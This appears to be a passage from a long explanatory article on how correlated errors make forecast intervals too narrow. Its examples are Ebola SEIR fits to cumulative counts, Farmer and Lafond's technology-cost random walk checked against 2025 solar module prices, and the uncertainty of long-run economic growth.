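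For totals up to weeks s and t, with s before t, the same calculation gives a correlation of √(s/t). This falls slowly as the weeks get further apart, and is still 0.72 for weeks 20 and 39. In a growing epidemic the later weeks usually have larger errors, which lowers the correlation a little. If the error variance grows by 30% a week, the correlation between neighbouring totals settles at about 0.88.

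Suppose a disease causes the same expected number of cases every week for 39 weeks. A forecaster estimates that number as the slope of a straight line fitted through zero to the running totals. The estimate's standard deviation is only 9% larger than that of the plain average of the weekly counts. But the textbook standard error is about 12 times too small, so the nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true number only about 13% of the time.

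As in the 20-year example, the line absorbs much of the error. The accumulated errors have an average variance of 20, but the scatter around the line has a variance of only about 4. The correlation between the totals causes the rest of the shortfall.

### The SEIR model and R0

The SEIR model divides a population into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. Infectious people infect susceptible ones, who then pass through the other groups at rates that depend on how long each stage lasts.

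The model's most important parameter is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. An epidemic can take off only if R0 is above 1. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives its link to the early growth rate of an SEIR epidemic:

R0 = (1 + growth rate × incubation period) × (1 + growth rate × infectious period)

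With an incubation period of 11.4 days, an infectious period of 7 days and growth of 2% a day, R0 is 1.23 × 1.14, or about 1.4.

The model has a deterministic and a stochastic version. The deterministic version always gives the same curve for the same parameters, so any gap between the curve and the data must be treated as measurement error, such as missing reports. In the stochastic version, who infects whom is random, so two epidemics with the same R0 can take quite different courses.

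### The simulation by King and colleagues

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the usual practice on artificial epidemics with a known R0. They generated 500 data sets of 39 weeks from a stochastic SEIR model at each of three levels of measurement noise. They fitted a deterministic version of the model to each data set twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the running totals.

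*Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2014 preprint) gives its simulation settings in an appendix. The true R0 was 1.4, each epidemic began with ten infected people in a population the size of Guinea's, and each case had a 20% chance of being reported. When the model predicted 100 reported cases in a week, the standard deviation of the measurement noise was 10 at the lowest noise level, 46 at the middle one and 71 at the highest.

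The estimates of R0 varied considerably from one data set to the next but showed little bias with either weekly counts or running totals, as expected, since both grow exponentially early on at a rate that depends on R0. With running totals, however, nominal 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. If the estimates were roughly normally distributed, those intervals were about an eighth as wide as they should have been.

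The deterministic model also greatly underestimated the measurement noise when fitted to the running totals, though it recovered the true level from the weekly counts. A modeller using the totals would have seen a curve that fit the data very closely and a small noise estimate. King and colleagues repeated the exercise with ordinary least squares, and coverage was again far below 99%.

The 25% is the coverage of a parameter, R0, not of a forecast of later cases.

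### From R0 to the forecast for Sierra Leone

An interval for R0 that is slightly too narrow can make a forecast much too narrow, because growth compounds. King and colleagues also fitted their models to the real case reports up to 1 October 2014. For Sierra Leone, the deterministic model fitted to running totals gave a 95% confidence interval for R0 of 1.25 to 1.31, and the stochastic model fitted to weekly counts gave 1.2 to 1.4. By the formula above, after 13 weeks, the length of their forecast, weekly cases would be roughly 3.2 to 4.2 times as high under the first interval and 2.6 to 6.2 times as high under the second.

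This is the first of three reasons they give for the deterministic model's narrow forecast band. The second is the low estimate of measurement noise. Sierra Leone was reporting about 300 cases a week at the end of the data. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of about 60 when estimated from weekly counts, but only about 20 when estimated from running totals.

The third reason is that the deterministic model has no random transmission. In a real epidemic, a few extra infections that occur by chance this week lead to more in the following weeks, so uncertainty should grow with the forecast horizon, but in the deterministic forecast it grows far too slowly.

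The first two reasons come from the running totals and the third from the choice of model. To separate them, King and colleagues fitted both models to both kinds of data. These are the 95% confidence intervals for R0:

| Model and data | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, weekly counts | 1.7–2.2 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Deterministic, weekly counts | 1.7–2.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Stochastic, running totals | 1.9–2.1 | 1.2–1.3 |
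| Deterministic, running totals | 1.9–2.1 | 1.25–1.31 |

For Liberia, switching to running totals cut the width of the interval from 0.5 to 0.2 with either model, while switching models made no visible difference. (Nobody would really fit a stochastic model to running totals with independent errors, since its simulated totals could go down.)

Deterministic models fitted to weekly counts can still give intervals that are too narrow. Ma simulated 400 SEIR epidemics and fitted two deterministic growth curves to the weekly cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the growth rate contained the true value 43% of the time with the logistic curve and 65% with the more flexible Richards curve. Ma attributes this low coverage to treating random transmission as measurement error. The shape of the curves may also have contributed, since neither exactly matches the output of an SEIR model.

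Random transmission also causes autocorrelation, even in counts that are not cumulative, because an epidemic that is ahead of the deterministic curve one week will probably be ahead of it the next. In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Mattamira and Feldman (2025) simulated 1,000 random epidemics for each of 16 combinations of transmission and recovery rates and compared them with that curve. In the example they plot, the autocorrelation of the deviations fell only slowly toward zero.

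### Comparing the data with simulations from the model

A stochastic model can also be wrong, and the usual residual tests do little to reveal it. They check for any autocorrelation, but even a correct epidemic model produces autocorrelated counts. A useful test would check whether the data are as autocorrelated as the model implies.

King and colleagues checked the fitted stochastic model by simulating 500 epidemics from it. For each one, they calculated the correlation between each week's cases and the previous week's, then compared the correlation in the real data with the 500 simulated values. If the model is right, the real value should be typical of the simulated ones.

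For Guinea, Liberia and the three countries combined, the autocorrelation in the real counts was at the extreme upper end of the simulated values. The simulations followed the overall trend but fluctuated more from week to week than the real counts did.

The model for Sierra Leone passed this check but did less well on harder ones. King and colleagues also compared the growth rate, the spread of the counts, and the autocorrelation at lags of one, two and three weeks, calculated after removing the exponential trend. On these measures, it seemed less plausible that the Sierra Leone data came from the model.

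So the model failed even when it included random transmission and was fitted to weekly counts. A likely reason is that an SEIR model assumes everyone in a country mixes evenly, while Ebola moved between local hotspots that flared up and died down. The wider forecast band is therefore an improvement but may not be wide enough. If real departures from the trend last longer than simulated ones, an interval for the total over several months will still be too narrow. King and colleagues compare the widths of their two bands but do not measure how often either would contain later case counts.

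### Intervals in the published Ebola models

In September 2014, during the epidemic, Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez warned in *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* that late points in a cumulative series are nearly 100% correlated, and that fitting to them can make confidence intervals far too narrow. They fitted to new cases instead. Two other recent papers they discuss had used cumulative counts.

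*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 16 single-country estimates of R0 that were based on case data and had a 95% interval. The median interval was about 85% narrower for models fitted to cumulative counts than for models fitted to weekly or similar counts, which suggests that ignoring correlation between errors narrowed intervals considerably in practice.

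If the wider intervals were correct and the estimates from cumulative counts were equally accurate, an interval 85% narrower would contain the true R0 only about 23% of the time. But the evidence behind this figure is thin. The cumulative group consists of 11 models from five publications, and the other group of five models from three. The groups also differed in more than the type of data, and the review couldn't adjust for all of these differences. The 85% figure agrees well with the simulation, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

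The review also found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further response to the epidemic were too high. Better intervals for R0 would not have solved this problem, because they describe uncertainty about transmission while the data were collected. They don't allow for people changing their behaviour or new treatment centres opening afterwards.

### Too much variance is a different problem from correlation

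Intervals for a reproduction number can also be too narrow when the errors are independent. Health agencies often track the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at the current stage of an epidemic. EpiEstim, a widely used program for estimating it, assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts usually vary more, for example because a few people infect many others.

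In *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) simulated epidemics with this excess variance. Nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true value 82% of the time when the variance was 1.5 times the mean, and 50% of the time when it was six times the mean. Standard errors that are too small by factors of √1.5 and √6 would produce almost exactly these figures.

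Correlation plays no part in this, because the model accounts for how each day's expected count depends on earlier counts, and the remaining errors are independent from day to day. The remedy is therefore to estimate the variance from the data instead of assuming it. Němcová and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. All three brought coverage close to the nominal level, although it fell slightly short with strong excess variance and only seven days of data.

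In the reanalysis of Ebola in Guinea, the Poisson intervals rarely included 1, so an official using them would nearly always have concluded that the epidemic was clearly growing or clearly shrinking. When the variance was estimated from the data, the intervals often included 1.

But estimating the variance doesn't solve the problem with fitting to running totals. King and colleagues' deterministic model allowed for more variance than a Poisson distribution, yet its coverage was still only about 25%, because the smooth totals made the estimated variance far too small. Mattamira and Feldman found something similar for random transmission. They tried several more realistic noise distributions, and even noise drawn from the actual deviations of simulated epidemics, but report that coverage was poor as long as the noise was independent from one time to the next.

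### When a quick deterministic fit is good enough

King and colleagues recommend fitting stochastic models to raw counts, never to cumulative counts, and avoiding deterministic forecasts altogether. Their argument is partly about computing time. Modellers used to choose deterministic models for their speed, but King and colleagues computed all their confidence intervals for the stochastic model in about 3.6 hours on a cluster of 100 processors. That is short compared with the weeks over which an epidemic unfolds, though not every health ministry has such a cluster or someone who can use it.

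More recent methods can also achieve good coverage with epidemic counts. *Marginal Likelihood Inference for Fitting Dynamical Survival Analysis Models* (2026) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values 91% to 96% of the time. These simulations only test coverage when the model is correct.

Eisenberg and colleagues make the best case for a quick fit. They fitted a deterministic model to cumulative counts, but because they knew the confidence intervals would be too narrow, they measured uncertainty another way. They drew 1,000 sets of values for most of the parameters from medically realistic ranges, fitted the remaining two to the data each time, and reported the full range of forecasts, which was wide. The best-fitting forecasts from data up to 1 October 2014 stayed close to the reported numbers for the first month and drifted further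 away in the second. They correctly showed the epidemic slowing in Liberia and still growing exponentially in Sierra Leone.

Much of this success came from a correction factor for the share of people at risk and the share of cases reported. Without it, the model kept forecasting too many cases once the epidemic had begun to slow. A stochastic SEIR model without such a factor would probably have had the same bias, with wider forecast intervals. But the factor only helped once the slowdown had begun to affect the data. For the three countries combined, its estimate fell from 0.38 with data up to 1 September to 0.0018 with one more month of data.

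A range like this has no nominal level. Nobody has said how often it should contain the outcome, so nobody can check whether it does. The same is true of the scenarios that US health officials published in June 2026 for a new Ebola outbreak in Central Africa, which ran from 10,000 to more than 20,000 cases depending on how quickly infected people were isolated, as Stobbe (2026) reported in *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases*. Scenarios can be useful for planning treatment centres, but they don't replace a prediction interval.

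Treating running totals as independent data is therefore harder to defend than using a deterministic model. A deterministic model fitted to weekly counts can be adequate when measurement noise is much larger than the randomness of transmission. Ma's example is deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, which represent only about 2% of cases. For other situations, Mattamira and Feldman offer a compromise that randomly shifts the deterministic curve in time and stretches it in height, so that deviations last for many weeks, as real ones do. This gave coverage comparable to full stochastic simulation with much less computation.

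A modeller who has only running totals can often recover the new cases. Towers and colleagues subtracted each total from the next and divided by the number of days between the two reports. If some differences are negative, the modeller can still fit the totals and get a reasonable interval without using the standard formula, by simulating noise in the new cases, adding it up, fitting the model to each simulated series of totals, and seeing how much the estimates vary.

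*Quantifying the shift in social contact patterns in response to non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a study of Covid-19 in Ontario, used a method of this kind with 1,000 simulated series. The method accounts for the correlation that comes from adding up the counts. But the study assumed Poisson noise around the reported data, so its intervals would still be too narrow if the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts, or if chance variation in transmission made the deviations persist.

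## Technology costs and the growth of error with horizon

The cost of a technology is by nature a running total of past changes, unlike Ebola case counts, which became running totals because health agencies added them up. If a manufacturer finds a way to make solar panels 10% cheaper, it still knows how to do so the next year, and later improvements start from the new cost. Forecasters can handle this by modelling the yearly changes in cost instead of its level. But the changes may be correlated from one year to the next, and even a short-lived correlation widens the uncertainty considerably over ten or twenty years.

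Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, to study how forecast error grows with the horizon. They wanted reliable prediction intervals for a single technology, such as solar panels, whose own record is too short to test such intervals. So they tested one model on all 53 technologies and used the combined errors to set the width of the intervals.

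### A random walk with drift

The model generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many technologies have a slower version of this pattern, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. A constant percentage change is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the model uses the natural logarithm of cost, y:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

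Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is an independent shock with standard deviation K. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Cost therefore falls by just under 10% in an average year, and a typical year's change differs from that by about 15%.

This is a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent. A trend line fitted to the level of costs assumes instead that a cost above the line will soon return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a trend line, especially at short horizons.

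Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also had reasons to avoid fitting levels. They studied experience curves, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In about half of their regressions of cost levels on cumulative production, the Durbin-Watson statistic was lower than the share of variance explained, a common warning sign that two series look related only because both have trends.

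To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest log cost and add τ times the estimated drift. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. Since these changes add up to the total change, their average is the latest log cost minus the log cost m years earlier, divided by m.

### Accumulated shocks and an uncertain drift

According to the model, the actual log cost after τ years will be the latest one, plus τ times the true drift, plus τ new shocks. Subtracting the forecast leaves

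error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + n_(t+1) + n_(t+2) + … + n_(t+τ)

The new shocks are independent, so their sum has a variance of τK². The estimated drift is an average of m independent changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying it by τ gives τ²K²/m. The estimate depends only on past shocks and the sum only on future ones, so the two variances add:

Var(error) = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

This is the formula in Hyndman's random walk example. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the sample, and the drift term is larger at longer horizons. With five yearly changes and a horizon of 20 years, the shock term is 20 and the drift term is 80.

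### Correlated yearly changes

Farmer and Lafond then allow each change to include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

With a moving-average error, a fraction θ of one year's shock carries over into the next year. For example, if θ is 0.5, a new process that cuts costs by 4% in its first year cuts them by about another 2% in its second, perhaps because slower factories adopt it then. Cost changes in consecutive years have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²). Changes two or more years apart are uncorrelated, whereas with AR(1) errors the correlation would fade gradually.

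The shock variance is now σ², and the total variance of a yearly change is K² = (1 + θ²)σ². If the forecaster keeps using the simple forecasting rule, the error variance is σ²A*, where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Writing A for τ + τ²/m and rearranging makes this easier to interpret:

A* = (1 + θ)² × A − 2θ − 2θ × A/m

The main term is (1 + θ)² × A. Each shock changes the cost when it arrives and again the following year by θ times as much, so its permanent effect is 1 + θ times its original size. This increases the uncertainty from future shocks and the uncertainty in the estimated drift, which is an average of correlated changes.

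The −2θ term corrects for the two ends of the forecast period. The shock in the final year has not yet had its second effect, and the last shock before the forecast has only its second effect left. Together they contribute 1 + θ² instead of (1 + θ)², which is 2θ less.

The last term, −2θ × A/m, makes the same correction for the ends of the past sample and also accounts for a partial cancellation. An upward shock in the last observed year raises the forecast by increasing the estimated drift, and it also raises the next year's actual cost because part of the shock carries over.

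When both the horizon and the sample are long, only the main term matters. The true error variance is then larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

This is the long-run variance of the yearly changes divided by their total variance. It can't exceed 2, the value at θ = 1. For θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond settled on, it is 1.9. The formula that assumes independence then gives intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.38, so a nominal 95% interval covers about 84% of outcomes.

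With a sample of 33 yearly changes, as for solar modules, the formulas give these results:

| Years ahead | Error variance if changes are independent | Error variance if θ = 0.63 | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 K² | 1.03 K² | 95% |
| 2 | 2.12 K² | 3.07 K² | 90% |
| 5 | 5.76 K² | 9.89 K² | 87% |
| 12 | 16.4 K² | 29.8 K² | 85% |
| 20 | 32.1 K² | 59.3 K² | 85% |

A forecaster who checked only the forecasts for the next year would find nothing wrong. Coverage drops sharply in the second year, when a future shock can first carry over, and changes little after about five years.

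### Testing the model on 53 technologies

The data come mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They classify 39 of these as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the records have only 15 or 20 yearly values.

They tested the model with hindcasts. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They used only five changes to leave more years to forecast. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

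K is about 0.02 for milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the K estimated for that forecast to make the errors comparable. They also divided by the square root of the variance factor for the horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow the same distribution, which lets Farmer and Lafond pool forecasts for different technologies and horizons.

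With only five changes, the estimate of K is very uncertain, so the pooled errors should follow a Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal. Even if the changes were independent, an interval of ±1.96 estimated standard deviations would cover only 88% of outcomes, and covering 95% would require a multiplier of 2.78. The test accounts for this, so a poor estimate of K is not counted as evidence of correlation.

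The forecasts also overlap. Forecasts for 1970 made in 1960 and 1961 share nine years of shocks, so they tend to err in the same direction. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the dataset with the same record lengths, drifts and values of K, and a chosen θ. They ran the same hindcasts on each copy and noted how much the average squared error varied across copies. The real errors should lie within the range of the simulated ones.

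The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent pieces of evidence. The record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list imply that US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of them. At the 20-year horizon, only nine technologies supply forecasts, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121. The results still hold when each technology gets equal weight and when a random half of the technologies is left out.

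Shocks to different technologies are independent in the simulated copies, but they may be correlated in the real data, since many of the chemicals share raw materials and their records cover similar years. Positive correlation would make the simulated ranges too narrow and make the evidence against low values of θ look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Independence underestimates the errors

Squared errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as they would be if the changes were independent. Errors this large were far outside the range of the simulated copies.

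With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors across all 20 horizons. Part of the factor of two comes from the larger error variance, which is about 1.7 times what it would be with independent changes when m is 5 and the horizon is long. The rest comes from the estimate of K², which is about 18% too low on average when it is based on five correlated changes. Together, the two effects give a factor of 1.7/0.82, or about 2.1.

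At horizons of one and two years, the actual errors were still a little larger than the model predicts, though within the simulated range. A few very large shocks could be the reason. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with such shocks and found that the shocks mostly increase errors at short horizons, so they cannot explain the large errors at long horizons.

### Two estimates of θ

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it makes the simulated forecast errors as large as the real ones. The more direct method, estimating θ from each technology's yearly changes and averaging the results, gave a much lower value.

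For eight technologies, the estimate was about 1 or −1, which usually means the estimation has failed or the model is wrong for that series. The estimates for the other 45 averaged 0.27, or 0.25 with more weight on technologies with more forecasts.

Naive 95% intervals at long horizons cover about 89% of outcomes if the true θ is 0.25, and about 84% if it is 0.63. Farmer and Lafond tested both values by comparing the distribution of the pooled errors with the predicted one. They rejected 0.25, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.011 depending on how they measured the difference, and accepted 0.63, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.21. The test is somewhat biased towards 0.63, because they had picked that value to fit the same errors.

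Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The 45 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35, so their average has a standard error of only about 0.05. Averaging many short records reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the records share.

Such a bias probably exists because, as in the 20-year example, estimating the average from the same data makes the remaining errors look less correlated than they are. If θ is 0.63, neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.45, but in a record of 15 changes the typical estimate is about 0.35, which corresponds to a θ of 0.40. Farmer and Lafond used a different estimation method, maximum likelihood, whose bias may not be the same, so this calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that bias explains only part of the gap.

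### Yearly averages of a random walk

A positive θ need not mean that technological progress has momentum. Farmer and Lafond point out that their yearly figures are often averages over the year. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, showed that averaging a random walk creates correlation between successive changes, even though the walk's own changes are independent.

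Suppose a price is constant except for one permanent rise of $10 in the middle of 2020. The average price for 2020 is $5 higher than for 2019, and the average for 2021 is $5 higher than for 2020. One shock therefore raises the annual average two years in a row. A shock in early January would appear almost entirely in the first of these rises, and one in late December almost entirely in the second.

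If shocks arrive evenly through the year, the correlation between one year's change and the next year's is 0.25. A shock with a share s of the year remaining adds s of its size to that year's change and 1 − s to the next year's. The covariance of the two changes is therefore the average of s(1 − s), or 1/6. Each change contains shocks from two years, so its variance is the average of s² plus the average of (1 − s)², or 2/3. Dividing 1/6 by 2/3 gives the correlation of 0.25.

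A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a θ of 0.27, the same as the plain average of the 45 estimates. Averaging alone could therefore produce the correlation in the technologies' own records. The match may be a coincidence, though, because not all the records are yearly averages and the estimates are probably biased downward.

The correlation still matters for a forecaster who uses averaged data. Averaging smooths yearly changes, reducing their variance to two-thirds of the true yearly shock variance. Accounting for the correlation multiplies the long-horizon variance by 1.5, which exactly offsets this reduction. A San José State University web page suggests avoiding the problem by using prices from a fixed point in each interval, such as its end, but this requires more detailed data than many old cost records contain.

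### What else θ may be absorbing

Averaging cannot explain why the forecast errors point to a θ as high as 0.63. One possible reason is correlation that lasts longer than a year. If changes followed an AR(1) model with φ = 0.31, neighbouring changes would have a correlation of only 0.31, but the long-run variance would be 1.9 times the total variance, the same as with θ = 0.63. Farmer and Lafond say that a model of this kind is far from implausible for many of the technologies. Estimates of θ from individual records would mostly reflect the modest correlation between neighbours, while long-range forecast errors would reflect the sum of all the correlations. (In economic growth, correlation may last for decades.)

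The drift could also change over time. If the drift in the forecast period typically differed from that in the five-year sample by half of K, this alone would double the squared error at 20 years. But a changing drift would make old data misleading, so longer samples should reduce errors less than the model predicts. Farmer and Lafond tried samples of up to 16 changes and found that errors fell roughly as they would with a constant drift. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for larger samples, so the test provides little evidence about slow changes.

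A further check suggests that a single θ does not describe the data well. Farmer and Lafond also made point forecasts with the correlated model and looked for the θ that gave the smallest errors. The best value was 0.26 for one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. If the model were right, it should be about the same at every horizon. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because even at one year the best θ improved the forecasts by only a few percent.

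Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty with experience curves for 51 technologies, nearly all from the same dataset. Matching the model to the forecast errors suggested a value of about 0.4, but this value varied with the sample length and the maximum horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was misspecified or that its parameters changed over time. This time they used the average of the estimates for the individual technologies, 0.19, and found that the forecast errors were compatible with the model.

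So 0.63 is better understood as a correction factor based on past forecast errors than as a measurement of the correlation between yearly changes. Part of it reflects that correlation, and part probably makes up for other faults of the model. A forecaster can still use it to set the width of an interval if the new technology behaves like the old ones, but it does not show that one good year for a technology will usually lead to another.

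Using too high a θ also does fairly little harm. If the true value is 0.25 and a forecaster uses 0.63, a long-range 95% interval is about 14% wider than necessary and covers about 97% of outcomes. If the two values are swapped, the interval covers about 92%. Using either value is better than assuming independence.

### The solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to the price of solar modules, the panels without installation or other equipment. The price fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. They used all 33 yearly changes in their series to estimate the drift and K.

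For 2025, 12 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12), or $0.25 in 2013 dollars. With independent changes, the standard deviation of the log error is 0.15 × √(12 + 144/33) = 0.607. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.96 × 0.607) = 3.28 gives a 95% interval of $0.08 to $0.81. With correlated changes (θ = 0.63), the standard deviation is 0.818, the factor is 4.97, and the interval is $0.05 to $1.23.

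The difference is larger for the probability of an extreme outcome. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If the changes are assumed to be independent, the same calculation gives 1.3%.

Solar's own record does not support the wider interval. Its estimated θ is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.17 based on 33 changes, so a true value of 0.63 seems unlikely. A forecaster has to choose between relying on one record of moderate length and relying on the pooled errors of 53 technologies that may not resemble solar. Farmer and Lafond chose the pooled errors because they consider estimates from a single record too unreliable.

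### The price in 2025

The outcome is now known, although the price depends on where the modules were sold. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quarterly Solar Industry Update* (2025), the global price was about $0.09 per watt in mid-2025, while modules in the United States cost about $0.27 per watt because of tariffs and other trade restrictions. pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025) reports a similar price of $0.092 per watt for a common type of module exported from China in February.

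These prices have to be converted to 2013 dollars. The price index in DBnomics' *Implicit price deflator for final sales to domestic purchasers* rose by 29.5% from 2013 to 2024. The index in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* rose by a further 2.8% in 2025. Together, these increases imply that a 2013 dollar was worth about $1.33 in 2025, so the global price was just under $0.07 in 2013 dollars.

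| θ | 95% interval for 2025, in 2013 dollars | Lower limit in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent changes) | $0.08 to $0.81 | $0.100 |
| 0.05 (solar's own estimate) | $0.07 to $0.86 | $0.095 |
| 0.25 (weighted average) | $0.06 to $1.02 | $0.079 |
| 0.63 (matched to forecast errors) | $0.05 to $1.23 | $0.066 |

The global price of $0.09 is just below the interval that assumes independent changes and inside the one that assumes θ = 0.63, at about the sixth percentile of that forecast. The median forecast was more than three times the actual price. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell by about 19% a year, roughly twice as fast as in the previous 33 years.

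This is only weak evidence for the wider interval, because the miss is just one cent and depends on the price series. Farmer and Lafond used data from consulting firms, which Lafond and colleagues describe as average selling prices. A worldwide average that included US sales at $0.27 could be slightly above $0.10, which would put it just inside the narrow interval.

In Europe, whether prices fall inside the intervals depends on the type of module. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives average prices of $0.15 per watt for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. In 2013 dollars these are about $0.11 and $0.20, inside both intervals. Low-cost modules averaged about $0.07, or $0.05 in 2013 dollars, which is below the narrow interval and close to the lower limit of the wider one. Our World in Data's *Solar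 photovoltaic module price* (2026) includes some of Farmer and Lafond's data, but switches to European prices from 2010 and ends in 2024.

Prices in 2025 may also have been lower than production costs justified. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity and intense competition led Chinese companies to sell modules close to or below manufacturing cost. In the first quarter of 2026, module prices in Europe began to rise again. The random walk treats every price change as permanent, including those caused by a glut, so it doesn't predict a recovery when the glut ends.

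### When one technology will undercut another

Farmer and Lafond also calculate the probability that solar modules will become cheaper than a competing technology. In their example, the competitor costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and has no downward trend. The median forecasts cross in 2024, whether or not the yearly changes are correlated.

Correlation affects how certain the forecaster can be before and after that date. If both technologies have a K of 0.15, the probability that solar is cheaper in 2030 is 66% with θ = 0.63, compared with 71% if changes are independent.

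Their calculation also treats the two technologies' errors as independent. If both use the same materials or depend on the same interest rates, their errors are probably positively correlated, which makes the difference less uncertain. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability for 2030 rises from 66% to 72%. In this example, the correlation between technologies slightly more than offsets the effect of the correlation between years.

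## Economic growth over decades

In economic growth, the most harmful correlation can come from swings so slow that a country's whole record contains only a few of them. US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the Second World War. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) describes how growth ran about one percentage point above that average in the early 1960s and late 1990s, and about one point below it in the 1970s and early 1980s.

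Swings of this size matter for forecasts that span decades. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, forecasts growth over 75 years to judge whether the Social Security trust fund will stay solvent. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it will be 2.7 times as high in fifty years, but at 1% it will be only 1.6 times as high.

### A drifting average that residual tests miss

Suppose yearly growth is a slowly drifting average plus independent noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, the same as that of yearly US growth per head from 1947 to 2014. The average changes each year by a random step with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, so over 65 years it typically moves by about 0.8 points.

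Suppose a forecaster with 65 years of data assumes that growth is independent from year to year and forecasts the past average. The drift gives neighbouring years a correlation of about 0.02. Subtracting the sample average lowers the correlation between residuals by nearly as much, so the expected estimate is practically zero. The band on an autocorrelation plot would be ±0.24, and a Durbin-Watson test would usually miss the correlation.

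| What is forecast | Naive 95% interval | Interval needed | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth next year | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points | 95% |
| Average of the next 25 years | ±1.1 points | ±1.5 points | 84% |
| Average of the next 50 years | ±0.9 points | ±1.5 points | 76% |

The naive interval narrows as the horizon grows, because independent noise averages out over more years, but the interval the forecaster needs hardly narrows between 25 and 50 years, because the average has more time to drift.

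The remedies that worked for AR(1) errors do little here. They rely on the estimated correlation between neighbouring years, which is almost zero, so they leave the interval nearly unchanged. If growth had a stable mean, the variance of its average over many years would be close to the long-run variance divided by the number of years. When the mean drifts, there is no fixed long-run variance, and the uncertainty depends on how long the slow movements last.

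Quarterly or monthly data wouldn't help much either. Müller and Watson calculate that with 60 years of data, uncertainty about average growth over the next 30 years depends almost entirely on movements slower than a ten-year cycle. Sixty years contain only six ten-year cycles, however often statisticians measure GDP.

Müller and Watson (2015), in *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, tested whether growth in US GDP per head from 1947 to 2014 has only short-lived correlation. The test did not reject this (p = 0.53), but the data were also compatible with slow movements that would make a long-range forecast much more uncertain.

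### How long shocks to growth last

Müller and Watson use a persistence parameter, d, to measure how long shocks last. At d = 0, a shock such as a recession may keep growth low for a year or two, but growth soon returns to a stable average. The level of income can still be permanently lower, because the lost growth is never made up. At d = 1, the growth rate is a random walk, so a fall of one percentage point lowers expected growth by one point in every later year.

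For values between 0 and 1, shocks fade, but much more slowly than with AR(1) errors. With negative values, slow growth tends to be followed by unusually fast growth, which brings income back towards its old trend line.

The value of d determines how much a longer horizon reduces uncertainty. For d between −0.5 and 0.5, the variance of an average over many years is roughly proportional to the number of years raised to the power 2d − 1. At d = 0, doubling the horizon therefore halves the variance.

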